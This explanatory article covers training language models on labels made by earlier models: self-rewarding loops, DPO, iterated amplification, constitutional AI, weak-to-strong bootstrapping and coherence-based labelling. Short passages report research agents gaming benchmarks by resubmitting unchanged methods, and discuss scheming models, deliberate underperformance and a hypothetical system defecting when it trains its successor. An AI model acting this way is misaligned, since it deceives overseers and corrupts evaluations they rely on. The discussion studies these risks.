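# Training models on labels made by earlier models: circular dependence, grounding and stability

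## How a model comes to be trained on its predecessors' labels

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Developers usually build one in two stages. Pretraining fits the model to a very large body of text, and post-training then adjusts it to follow instructions, solve problems and avoid harmful content. Much of post-training uses labels, which record that one answer is better than another, or that an answer is right. At first only people could supply good enough labels, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Models now supply a large share of them, partly because their labels are cheaper. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, while a label from a strong model costs less than a cent.

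The saving makes a new model dependent on labels from an earlier model, which may itself have learned from the labels of a still earlier one. In some pipelines, the model being trained labels its own answers. It is then unclear what ties the labels to the answers that are correct or that people would prefer, and whether more rounds of such training improve a model, leave it unchanged, or damage it.

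### One loop, step by step

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), for example, starts from a seed consisting of a pretrained model and a few thousand examples built on human-written answers and human rankings. After initial training on these examples, each round goes as follows.

1. A model writes new prompts in the style of the seed's prompts.
2. The current model generates several answers to each prompt (four, in this recipe).
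3. A judge scores every answer from 0 to 5. The answers with the highest and lowest scores become a pair, the higher one marked as preferred. Tied pairs drop out.
4. Training adjusts the model's weights so that preferred answers become more probable relative to rejected ones.
5. The new model takes the place of the current one, and the loop returns to step 1.

Human judgement entered only through the seed. The loop was not fully closed, though, because a separate commercial model, Claude 2, compared successive checkpoints, and its comparisons determined when each training run stopped. Small outside influences like this are easy to overlook when describing a pipeline as self-contained.

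Step 3 produces preference labels, each recording that one of two answers to the same prompt is better. A developer with enough of these labels can train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt x and an answer y and outputs a score r(x, y). Training sets the scores so that the difference between two answers' scores predicts how often labellers prefer one to the other. The reward model is useful because it can then score answers that no labeller has seen, but those scores can be unreliable.

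Reinforcement learning puts the score to work. The model being trained, called the policy, generates answers, and training raises the probability of those with high scores. Without a brake the policy would drift towards answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the scores mean little. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this stage. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(p/q) over answers drawn from the new policy p, with q as the reference. The best policy under this objective has an exact form, set out in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025):

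p(y|x) = q(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The new policy is the reference policy reweighted by the reward, with Z(x) rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to one. The smaller β is, the further the reward can move the policy from the reference. An answer with zero probability under q also has zero probability under the new policy.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, usually called DPO, that needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Solving the formula for r gives the reward of an answer as β·log(p(y|x)/q(y|x)) plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. That term cancels when two answers are compared, so the labels can train the policy directly, through an ordinary classification loss that widens the gap between the two log ratios in each pair. The reference policy in the ratios serves the same purpose as the KL penalty.

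Both methods accept labels from any source. In AI feedback, the source is a model that reads a prompt with two answers and picks the better one, sometimes against a written list of principles, as in Anthropic's constitutional AI. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while model labels have low noise and high bias. Over a chain of training rounds, this difference probably matters more than the price. Noise tends to average out over many labels, but a bias that the labeling model applies to every pair remains, and the next model learns it as though it were part of the task.

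### Who does the judging

Different models can act as the judge in step 3, and the choice changes the logical structure of the whole process. A frozen judge is a model that the developer fixes before the first round and keeps throughout. A previous-round judge is the model produced by the last round, which labels the data for the next one. A self-judge is the model being trained, which produces both the answers and the scores, so the scoring shifts with every update. Despite its title, "Self-Rewarding Language Models" (Yuan et al.) uses a previous-round judge, because each model finishes labelling before its successor's training begins.

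When the previous round's model acts as judge, each model depends on the one before it. The third model depends on the second's labels, the second on the first's, and the first on the seed. No model depends on itself, even indirectly. With a frozen judge, the chain is shorter because every round depends on the same judge, which depends on the data it was trained on. Both chains are well-founded, meaning that tracing the dependence backwards always leads to a starting point.

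When a model judges its own outputs, the training target is the policy that does best as judged by that same policy, so the definition is circular. The way to study such a target is as a fixed point, a policy that further training would leave unchanged. There may be no fixed point, one, or several. If there are several, the one that training reaches can depend on where it starts.

A small worked example shows the difference. Let the reward be the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to an answer. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) analyse this reward in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, with a fixed base model as the judge. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Set β = 2 and keep the reference model fixed. If the reference model is also the judge, the formula above raises the probability of A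 to 0.65, and further rounds change nothing. If the judge is the model from the previous round, the probability of A rises to 0.65, 0.67, 0.68 and so on, approaching 0.69. If the model judges itself, the fixed point is 0.69. The previous-round chain therefore approaches the same policy that the circular definition gives, which suggests that the difference between a chain and a circle becomes small after many rounds.

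If the penalty is weakened to β = 0.5 and the judge is still the previous round's model, starting from the reference, the probability of A now rises to 0.77, then 0.94, then above 0.99. Certainty in B is also a stable fixed point, and the process would converge to it if the first judge gave A a probability below 0.4. The calculation does not use any information about which answer is correct.

There is also a limiting case with no judge at all. If a successor simply learns to reproduce its predecessor's output, then the loss is smallest when the two distributions are identical, as Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) point out in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. Every model is a fixed point of pure imitation. Whatever direction a loop has comes from the selection in step 3, or from accidents of sampling and optimisation. (This bit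 of algebra does not depend on their much broader and more disputable thesis, that self-improvement will not get far unless systems build and test explicit models such as programs or equations.)

Developers already use several of these arrangements in production. Lambert names Alibaba's Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, Zhipu AI's GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as leading models trained with newer forms of distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's output. His references include the technical reports on Qwen3 (2025) and MiMo-V2-Flash (January 2026). In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher supplies a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word), so the teacher acts as a frozen judge that marks every step. For MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, separate groups could first train specialist models, which then served together as teachers of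 the final model. Cursor's coding model Composer 2.5, built on the open model Kimi K2.5, comes closer to judging itself. It reviews its own attempts against a list of common bugs and inserts a hint where it finds one. Training then moves its behaviour without the hint towards its behaviour with the hint, alongside other objectives such as whether the code is correct. Earlier models can also filter pretraining data. *If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (Young, 2026) notes that Meta reportedly used Llama 2 to filter the training data of Llama 3. Lambert says frontier laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and people are still needed to set ground truth.

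### A chain can have a beginning and still lose its target

In practice, even a model that judges its own outputs is trained one step at a time. The scores at each update come from the weights as they were just before it, so every training history has a first step when examined in enough detail. Every training history is therefore well-founded in this sense, which proves little. It matters more whether the labels are grounded, meaning that they still carry information about the real target after passing through however many models.

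Labels can easily have one of the two properties without the other. A seed judge might be mostly sound but slightly favour longer answers. The first round would then make the model somewhat wordier, and that model, as the next judge, would favour length a little more. After enough rounds, the judge might prefer the longer answer in every pair. Each label would still be traceable to human data through an unbroken chain, but it would indicate only which answer was longer.

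In Young's proposal for filtering training data, a model scores every document in a corpus against a written set of principles and removes the bad ones. A new model trains on what is left, and the cycle repeats. Since filtering only removes documents from a finite collection, the process must settle after at most as many rounds as there are documents. Young calls the result a self-consistent corpus, meaning that a model trained on it would remove nothing from it. The proof makes no assumption about the quality of the filter, and even an empty corpus meets the definition. Young acknowledges that the guarantee does not extend to alignment with human values and that nobody has yet run the experiment.

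Grounded labels can also be inaccurate. If a judge picked the worse answer in every pair, its labels would carry full information about which answer is better, and anyone who knew they were inverted could flip them. However, no one could detect the inversion from the labels alone. Grounding also does not require much human text. Zenil and colleagues give the examples of chess programs that generate all their own games while the rules and the winning condition stay fixed outside the program, and of theorem provers whose proofs must pass an independent checker.

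### What computation can add

Information theory sets a ceiling on what any closed chain can achieve. Let T stand for the target, say the correct answers to a list of questions, and S for everything in the seed. Let L be the labels after any number of rounds. If the rounds add only computation, and random numbers that have nothing to do with T, then

I(T; L) ≤ I(T; S)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. This is the data-processing inequality: processing alone cannot add information about the target. Where each round sees nothing but the output of the round before, the quantity can only stay level or fall as the chain lengthens. Keeping the seed data available to later rounds protects what was there at the start, though it cannot raise the ceiling.

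The inequality limits information but not accuracy, so it doesn't rule out self-improvement, although at first it seems to. Huang and colleagues begin from this puzzle. The inequality allows for an observer with unlimited computing power, who would already have extracted everything the seed contains, and real models fall far short of that.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) illustrate the point with encrypted messages in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. In Shannon's sense, an intercepted message holds as much information about the enemy's plans as its plain text does, because unlimited computation could decrypt it. But the encrypted version is almost useless to any reader with realistic computing power. Their measure, V-information, counts only how much data improves the predictions that a given family of models, V, can make. By this measure, decryption creates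 information, so the data-processing inequality no longer holds.

Zenil and colleagues give a still simpler case. One of n boxes contains a mark, and an observer may open only b of them. The full row of boxes contains log₂ n bits of information about the mark's location, but the observer learns only log₂ n − ((n − b)/n)·log₂(n − b) bits on average. Opening more boxes reveals more of the information that was there from the start. With eight boxes, opening four yields an average of two of the three bits.

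Calculating the probability a language model assigns to a given answer takes little compute, but finding the most probable of all possible answers is intractable in the worst case (NP-hard), as Huang and colleagues show. A model can therefore have a usable ranking of answers that its ordinary output does not reflect, because there are answers it has not yet generated or compared. Sampling many answers, scoring them and training the model on the best brings its ordinary output closer to that ranking. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, choosing among 50 samples by the model's own score often beat greedy decoding, the standard method of taking the most probable token at each step. Whether the answers a model ranks highest are also correct varies between models and tasks.

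Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) go further in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, using the example of AlphaZero. It learned superhuman chess from only the rules and a training algorithm, both short to write down, and ended with megabytes of learned structure in its weights. They define epiplexity as the amount of structure that an observer with limited computation can extract from data, excluding what stays unpredictable to that observer. They trained language models to predict the result of running simple cellular automata (rows of cells that each update from their immediate neighbours) for 48 steps from random starting rows. Although the three update rules were nearly identical, the models mastered the output of rule 15 almost at once, made no progress on rule 30, and kept learning from rule 54 for as long as they had computing power.

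So extra computation on fixed inputs sometimes produces data worth learning from, and sometimes produces noise. That answers the blanket objection to training on model-made data. It is a weaker answer to the worry about labels, because epiplexity measures how much structure there is to learn and, by design, not whether that structure is relevant to any particular task. The structure in AlphaZero's data was relevant to winning because the rules of chess decided every game, but no such rules decide whether a judge's opinion of an essay is right.

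### How errors pass from round to round

The inequality gives a ceiling but no rate. For a feeling of the rate, a toy model is enough. Let e(t) be the share of wrong labels in round t, and suppose

e(t+1) = g·e(t) + d

where g is how strongly one round's label error passes to the next, and d is the new error that each round adds. Start with one label in ten wrong, e(0) = 0.10, and let each round add d = 0.02.

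| Round | g = 0.5 | g = 0.9 | g = 1 | g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

When g is below 1, the error levels off at d/(1 − g). For g = 0.5 that is 0.04, well below the starting value. For g = 0.9 it is 0.20, twice the starting value, so the error can grow even when each round shrinks the errors it inherits. The error falls only if d, the new error added each round, is less than (1 − g)·e(0), the old error removed in the first round. At g = 1 the error grows linearly, and above 1 it grows exponentially.

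These numbers do not describe a real system. In practice, g is unlikely to stay constant, and the share of errors cannot exceed 1. The toy model also treats all mistakes alike, though scattered and shared mistakes probably behave differently. A student trained on many labels can average out scattered mistakes, which keeps g low, but a consistent bias passes on nearly intact. If the judge also favours the kind of mistake the policy already tends to make, g could exceed 1.

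The same recursion can describe the effect of outside information. In the model that Zenil and colleagues work through, each round mixes a share α of the true distribution into the current one, so the gap between model and truth is multiplied by 1 − α. This corresponds to g = 1 − α and d = 0. At α = 0.1, about 59 per cent of the original gap remains after five rounds. They assume that the correcting data is perfect and the fitting exact, and they leave out both the judge and the policy's influence on it. Opinions differ on whether anything other than outside data can keep g low, such as a good enough first model or the model's agreement with itself.

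## The view that a sound first model and sound steps are enough

One view is that a chain of models stays reliable if the first model is reliable and each round of training preserves that reliability. The reasoning has the form of a proof by induction. Let P be the desired property, for instance "gives a harmful answer to at most one prompt in a thousand", and let M(0), M(1), M(2), ... be the successive models.

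- Base case: M(0) has P.
- Step: if M(n) has P, then M(n+1), the model that M(n) helps to train, also has P.

If the first model has property P, and every model with P trains a successor that also has P, then every model in the chain has P, however long the chain is, and nobody needs to compare the hundredth model with human judgement. The induction fails if each successor is only nearly as good as its predecessor, because one harmful answer in a thousand can become two, then three. P must also include whatever makes a model a competent and honest trainer of the next one, as well as good behaviour towards users, because the induction depends on both.

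*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024) describes a long-standing idea in alignment research, in which people align a model only slightly more capable than themselves, use it to align a somewhat smarter one, and continue. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers a far-reaching version, in which AI systems do virtually all the work of developing more capable and aligned successors. For that to go well, the systems must not be scheming, meaning secretly working against the people who rely on them.

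### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned this reasoning into a training procedure meant for tasks too large for any person to do or even judge, such as comparing two designs for a city's transit system. The method assumes that a person can break a piece of the task into clearly smaller parts and can do the smallest parts unaided (OpenAI, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification*, 2018). For example, nobody can oversee the whole security of a large computer network, but a person can separate attacks on the servers from attacks on the routers, and can tell whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

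A round of iterated amplification goes as follows.

1. A person, H, receives a question and writes a subquestion that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of the current model, X, answers the subquestion. H can ask several more, each answered by a separate copy.
3. H combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question. Amplify(X) stands for this team of one person and several copies.
4. Training teaches X to produce the team's final answer directly, without the subquestions.

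A second model learns to imitate how the person, H, splits questions and combines answers. To save H's time, this model takes H's place in the team that produces the training data for X.

A critical post, *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, writes the procedure as a recursion:

A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

where "distil" refers to the imitation in step 4. The recursion divides the inductive step in two. The team must have P whenever the copies in it have P, and imitation must then carry P over from the team to the new model. Either half can fail without the other.

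The training target depends on the model being trained. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines the method as repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M), the team that contains M. When M improves, the team improves too, and the answers that M should imitate change. The only standard for a good answer is how the person chooses and combines subanswers, because this set-up has no outside measure. In their experiments, Christiano and colleagues took the subanswers from a running average of their model, X, over about a thousand training batches, because early runs suggested that this made training more stable. Their method therefore falls between a previous-round judge and a self-judge.

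The experiments used five toy tasks. One was to apply a permutation (a reshuffling of 64 items) up to 63 times and say where a given item ends up. Another was to find the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links. A hard-coded program did the splitting instead of a person. Amplification solved all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown compared with ordinary training on the correct answers, and used about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting program, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

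So a moving target need not make training unstable. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not test the assumption the method needs most, that people can split up real questions well enough. In a post, *Capability amplification* (2019), Christiano called one part of the programme, making a stronger agent out of weaker ones, less tractable than the other research problems he had outlined.

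### When the target has one answer and when it has several

A fixed point of iterated amplification is a model that already gives every answer the person would give with that model's help. How the subquestions relate to the questions they came from determines whether there is exactly one such model.

Suppose every question has a depth. The person answers questions of depth 0 unaided, and a question of depth d leads only to subquestions of lower depth. If the person always splits questions and combines answers in the same way, the fixed point is unique. All fixed points must agree on the depth-0 answers, since the model plays no part in them. They must therefore agree at depth 1, where the person combines depth-0 answers, and so on upwards. Because this induction starts from the person's own answers, training with perfect imitation reaches the right answers at depth d after d + 1 rounds from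 any starting model, even one that answers at random.

The permutation task has this structure. At the first level, applying the permutation two or three times takes only direct lookups, which always return the correct result. Four to seven applications need two answers from the first level, eight to fifteen need two from the second, and the highest powers, 32 to 63, are on the fifth level. The loop is also not closed, because every decomposition ends in lookups, which supply true facts about the problem.

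Bounded depth makes the target unique, but errors can still build up. Christiano and colleagues found that the team was slightly less accurate at each depth than the model was one level down, because one answer needs several correct subanswers. The model was always less accurate than the team it imitated. A fifth-level answer rests on 16 first-level answers. If each of these were independently right 99 per cent of the time and nothing else went wrong, the fifth-level answer would be right about 85 per cent of the time.

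The result can be different when a model's labels depend on its own answers. In the shortest-path task, the program finds the first step from x to y partly by querying the model for that same step. It gets a second candidate by either querying the model again or picking a random neighbour of x. If both candidates are real neighbours, it keeps the one the model estimates is closer to y. Without the random neighbour, training would reinforce many wrong answers. For example, a model that always outputs a detour would supply that detour as both candidates. The random neighbour prevents this because it will eventually lie on a shorter route.

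Self-reference can also allow only one answer. Suppose a person estimates a quantity by giving weight 0.3 to their own fixed estimate and 0.7 to the current model's. Each round multiplies the gap between any two possible models by 0.7, so all starting points lead to the same fixed point, the person's own estimate. More generally, if a round of amplifying and imitating always multiplies the distance between two models by at most some fixed factor below 1, there is exactly one fixed point.

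Suppose the person passes their yes-or-no question unchanged to three copies and takes the majority answer. If each copy independently answers yes with probability p, the majority answer is yes with probability 3p² − 2p³. Starting from p = 0.6, the next two rounds give 0.65 and 0.72, and the sequence converges to 1. Starting from 0.4, it converges to 0. Both limits are stable, and the first model's p determines which one the sequence reaches, regardless of which answer is correct. A good first model is therefore essential here, although it makes no difference to the bounded decompositions.

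### Written principles in place of labels

Christiano and colleagues kept a person (or a program) inside each round. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, moved most of the human contribution to the start. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harmfulness. Human input on that question consisted of a "constitution" of about ten plain-language principles and a few worked examples.

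Bai and colleagues started from a model they had already trained to be helpful, using human feedback. In the first stage, this model answered prompts designed to draw out harmful responses, criticised its answers in the light of a principle, and rewrote them, often several times. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model read pairs of answers and picked the better one according to a principle. The researchers used these choices as preference labels to train a reward model for reinforcement learning.

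| Part of the pipeline | From people | From a model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assistant | Labels for helpfulness | The answers being compared |
| Critique and revision | Principles, worked examples, and prompts that crowdworkers wrote to provoke harmful answers | First answers, critiques, rewritten answers |
| Preference labels | Labels for helpfulness; principles for harmlessness | Labels for harmlessness |
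| Final comparison of assistants | Crowdworkers' preferences | The answers being compared |

Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained with human labels for harmlessness. To test whether models could judge answers well, Bai and colleagues used 438 pairs of answers that they had ranked themselves. Large models were noticeably more accurate when they reasoned in writing before choosing, and averaging over five such passages of reasoning improved accuracy slightly more. The trend suggested that models larger than 52 billion parameters, the largest size tested, would match reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

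This is good evidence for one inductive step from a strong base. That base included more than the ten principles. To apply a principle about choosing the less harmful answer, the judge had to rely on an understanding of "harmful" that it had learned from human text and human feedback. Bai and colleagues did not use the finished assistant as the judge for another generation, so their results do not show whether the model's interpretation of the principles would stay the same over many rounds.

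### Bootstrapping through models of increasing size

Burns and colleagues tested a chain of several steps. Their general set-up has a weak model label data for a stronger one. The weak model first learns the task from correct labels, and the stronger model then trains only on the weak model's predictions. A third training run gives the strong model correct labels, to show what it could have achieved. They measure success as the performance gap recovered:

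PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong model with correct labels − weak supervisor)

If the weak supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 75 and the strong model with correct labels 90, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors. On 22 language benchmarks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. When predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred, students usually recovered only about a tenth of it.

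The bootstrapping experiment replaced the single jump from the weak model to the largest with three smaller ones. The weak model labelled chess puzzles for a somewhat larger model, which labelled puzzles for a larger one still, which then labelled them for the largest. Only the first model was trained on correct labels. With a single jump, the student's accuracy levelled off as the gap between the models widened, but with bootstrapping it kept rising, and the largest students benefited most. Preliminary experiments found small gains on the language benchmarks and none in predicting human preferences.

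Burns and colleagues suggest that smaller steps helped in chess because a student there recovered less of the gap the further it was ahead of its supervisor. A wide gap did not have this effect in the other two settings, so smaller steps had little to fix. The failure on preferences is the most relevant result for preference labels, and it counts against treating bootstrapping as a general solution.

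The chess result also depends on the students' pretraining, which the bare induction leaves out. Each student is larger than its supervisor and has learned more in pretraining, and Burns and colleagues think the weak labels mainly bring out what the student already knows. New information about the task can therefore enter at every step, which would not happen if each student were simply a copy of its supervisor. Students still agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which means that they had learned some of the supervisors' errors, though larger students did this less than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues caution that future models may be much better at predicting human mistakes, which would make a human supervisor's errors easier to copy. They also leave open whether longer chains would collapse.

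Later work has tried to improve the labels that weak models produce. In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained several weak models one after another on human-level labelled data and combined their predictions token by token. Strong students trained on the combined labels did better, both on questions like those in the training data and on questions from other sources.

### Models that prepare their successors

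A model can also influence its successor by filtering the successor's pretraining text, as in Young's proposal. The guarantee that this filtering eventually settles does not limit how much harmful content remains. To get a limit, Young also assumes that each round removes a fraction p of the remaining harmful content, which leaves a fraction (1 − p)ⁿ after n rounds. This requires the filter to stay as good as it was, but not to improve.

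This is the simplest form of the inductive step, and it is probably too optimistic. Suppose the filter catches 90 per cent of one kind of harmful document, which makes up four-fifths of the total, and never catches the rest. The first round removes 72 per cent of all harmful documents. At that rate, the formula predicts that about 2 per cent will remain after three rounds, but the true figure is 20 per cent because most of the documents left after the first round are ones the filter cannot recognise. Young expects diminishing returns but replies that a second pass can still be worthwhile, because removing 80 per cent and then half of the remainder removes 90 per cent in all.

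A more serious worry, which Young also raises, is that a model may need to have seen harmful text to recognise it. In that case p would fall as the corpus became cleaner. Young suspects the opposite, that harmful text would stand out more to a model trained on clean text, but thinks experiments should settle the question. Harm can also come from combinations of documents that each look harmless, and a filter that reads one document at a time would leave these in. Young's bound on the loss of useful documents doesn't hold as stated. It is meant to guarantee, for any subset of the corpus, that little usefulness is lost if few documents are both harmful and useful. But the empty subset loses every useful document, however small that overlap is. The bound needs at least the condition that the filter never removes a harmless document.

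*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), published by Anthropic in August 2026, provides experimental evidence for a different kind of preparation. In the study, research agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open-weight models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training). Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, had about 30 minutes on one processor to apply it, received scores on several benchmarks and tried again. The rules forbade copying behaviour from a stronger model, using benchmark data, and significantly reducing general ability.

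The best methods closed between 26 per cent (sycophancy) and 96 per cent (reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success) of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. For all ten failures, they also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held when Chen and colleagues reapplied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When the agents had only one benchmark to work on, the improvement did not generalise.

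For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average. The agents had an advantage, because the researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas. The agents' best method was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which favours lucky results. Chen and colleagues accept both points and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

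Another experiment in the study comes closer to the induction. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher on a general index of model ability (158 against 156). After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best data set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, as measured by an automated audit that tests a model in adversarial scenarios. The released Opus 4.8 reached 72 per cent after Anthropic's full alignment training.

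So a model can do much of the work of correcting a slightly stronger successor, at least where someone can measure the fault. In every case, improvement was measured by external benchmarks or audits that the agents could not alter. Even so, Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. The study also covers only one generation, so none of the corrected models went on to correct another. Nobody tested whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

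### How failures add up over many rounds

None of these experiments ran for more than a few generations, but the induction is supposed to hold for any number. If each round independently has a 1 per cent chance of losing P, and P never comes back once lost, the chance that P survives 50 rounds is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent. For that chance to be 99 per cent, the risk per round would have to be about 0.02 per cent.

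The result is very different if later rounds can undo a failure. If a round that starts from a bad model has a 10 per cent chance of producing a good one, the chance of having a good model settles at about 91 per cent. Whether repair is possible depends on the kind of failure. A model that has become somewhat careless may still help to train a careful successor, but one that is working against its developers would have reason to pass the problem on.

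Correlation between rounds can make a chain more likely to survive. In the extreme case, the only risk is a single hidden flaw that has a 1 per cent chance of being present and spoils every round if it is. The chain then has a 99 per cent chance of surviving all 50 rounds, which is higher than if each round carried its own independent 1 per cent risk. But if one failure makes the next more likely, the risk grows along the chain, and a figure measured in the first few rounds will be too low for the later ones.

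Supporters of the inductive view argue that a round can remove errors as well as add them, and do not usually claim that each round is perfect. In the error recursion, this means keeping g below 1. Suppose that a team needs ten correct subanswers and that each is wrong 1 per cent of the time, independently. The team is then wrong 9.6 per cent of the time, and 63 per cent of the time after a second such round. If three independent copies answer each subquestion and the majority decides, the error rate for each subanswer changes from e to 3e² − 2e³. The team is then wrong only 0.3 per cent of the time, less than the 1 per cent it started from, and its error rate keeps falling in later rounds. But if each copy starts out wrong 5 per cent of the time, the team's error rate rises to 7 per cent, then 13, then 39 over three rounds. The threshold for this procedure is about 3.5 per cent, so whether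 a first model is good enough depends on the step used.

The chance of losing P would add up differently too. If it starts at 1 per cent and halves with each round, P survives the whole chain with a probability of about 98 per cent, however long the chain is. This requires the risk to keep falling towards zero. If each round also adds a small fixed risk, for instance through imperfect imitation, the probability of keeping P again falls with every round, though more slowly.

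Voting works only to the extent that the copies make different mistakes. In the example with ten subanswers, if the error rate stays at 1 per cent but a fifth of the errors affect all three copies at once, the team is wrong about 2.2 per cent of the time after voting. Errors more than double in one round, even though four-fifths of the copies' errors are independent. Copies of one model have the same weights and much the same blind spots, so they are likely to share many errors.

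Some proposals go further in reducing errors than a simple majority of three. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol have several language-model checkers vote on each answer. If too few approve, a new answer replaces it and the checkers vote again. Watts and Sokol choose the settings that reach a given expected failure rate at the lowest cost. However, more votes cannot remove a mistake that every checker makes. An online discussion, *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, suggests using a deliberately varied population of AI systems, which would fail in slightly different ways and could detect and correct one another's faults.

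Another way to save the induction is to weaken P. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) argues that training models by having them argue against each other can cap the share of misaligned outputs, and that continued training can maintain the cap while the model is in use. The argument assumes that the model does not deliberately underperform during training, and is meant for settings where a few mistakes are tolerable. Training a successor may not be such a setting, since a single bad decision affects every later model. The same online discussion considers a system that does months of ordinary work safely but plans to defect once it has the job of creating its successor. The participant who raises the case thinks developers might be able to detect such a plan in the system's thoughts. They could not expect to find it by measuring error rates on the ordinary work.

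## The view that a model's own consistency can replace outside labels

The inductive view depends on a sound first model and training steps that keep its successors sound. A less demanding view is that pretraining on human text has already given a model concepts such as correctness, truthfulness and helpfulness, so labels do not have to teach them. On this view, training only has to draw out what the model knows, and the model's own consistency can guide this because true answers tend to agree with one another.

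As with voting among copies of a model, agreement is evidence of a correct answer only to the extent that mistakes differ. Suppose two people solve the same problem independently and each is right half the time. If there are ten equally likely wrong answers, they will agree on the right answer 25 per cent of the time and on the same wrong answer 2.5 per cent of the time, so when they agree, they are right 91 per cent of the time. But if everyone who gets the problem wrong makes the same mistake, they will also agree on the wrong answer 25 per cent of the time, and their agreement is no evidence that they are right.

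The coherence theory of justification is a similar idea in philosophy. On this theory, a belief is justified when it fits well with a person's other beliefs, and no belief has to serve as a foundation for the rest. The standard objection is that a coherent set of beliefs can be false. The events in a novel can fit together even though they never happened. Two coherent sets of beliefs can also contradict each other. Coherence theorists often reply that perception keeps adding beliefs nobody chose, which limits how far a coherent set can stray from the facts.

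Pretraining does a similar job for a language model, because much of the text was written by people who had observed what they described. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that the supervision in label-free methods is already present in the pretrained model. The search for coherent answers uses no labels, but it starts from a model trained on outside information, so the view is best understood as a claim that no more outside information is needed after pretraining.

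### Searching for labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, turned this idea into a training method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM). It starts with a pretrained model and a list of unlabelled claims, such as "this solution is correct" or "response A is more helpful and harmless than response B". The task is to mark every claim true or false. ICM gives a whole set of labels, D, the score

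U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is mutual predictability. To compute it, one hides each label in turn, shows the model all the other labelled claims, and sums the log probabilities that the model gives to the hidden labels. I(D) counts the pairs of labels that break a simple logical rule, such as the rule that two different answers to one problem cannot both be right. The weight α sets the balance between P(D) and I(D).

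Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests. The labels false, true, false, true satisfy the logical rule, and each is easy to predict from the others. The opposite labels would satisfy the rule equally well. They score lower only because the model already partly understands the word "harmless".

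With a few thousand claims there are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM searches.

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight, and repairs any that break the rule.
2. It picks another claim and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the other labels. This can be a claim that already has a label, so the search can correct earlier mistakes.
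3. If the new label conflicts with an old one, it compares the consistent ways to label the two claims and keeps the one with the highest score.
4. It accepts the new set if the score has risen. If the score has fallen, it still accepts the set with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on, which helps it to escape from a poor early labelling.
5. When the search ends, the pretrained model trains on the finished labels.

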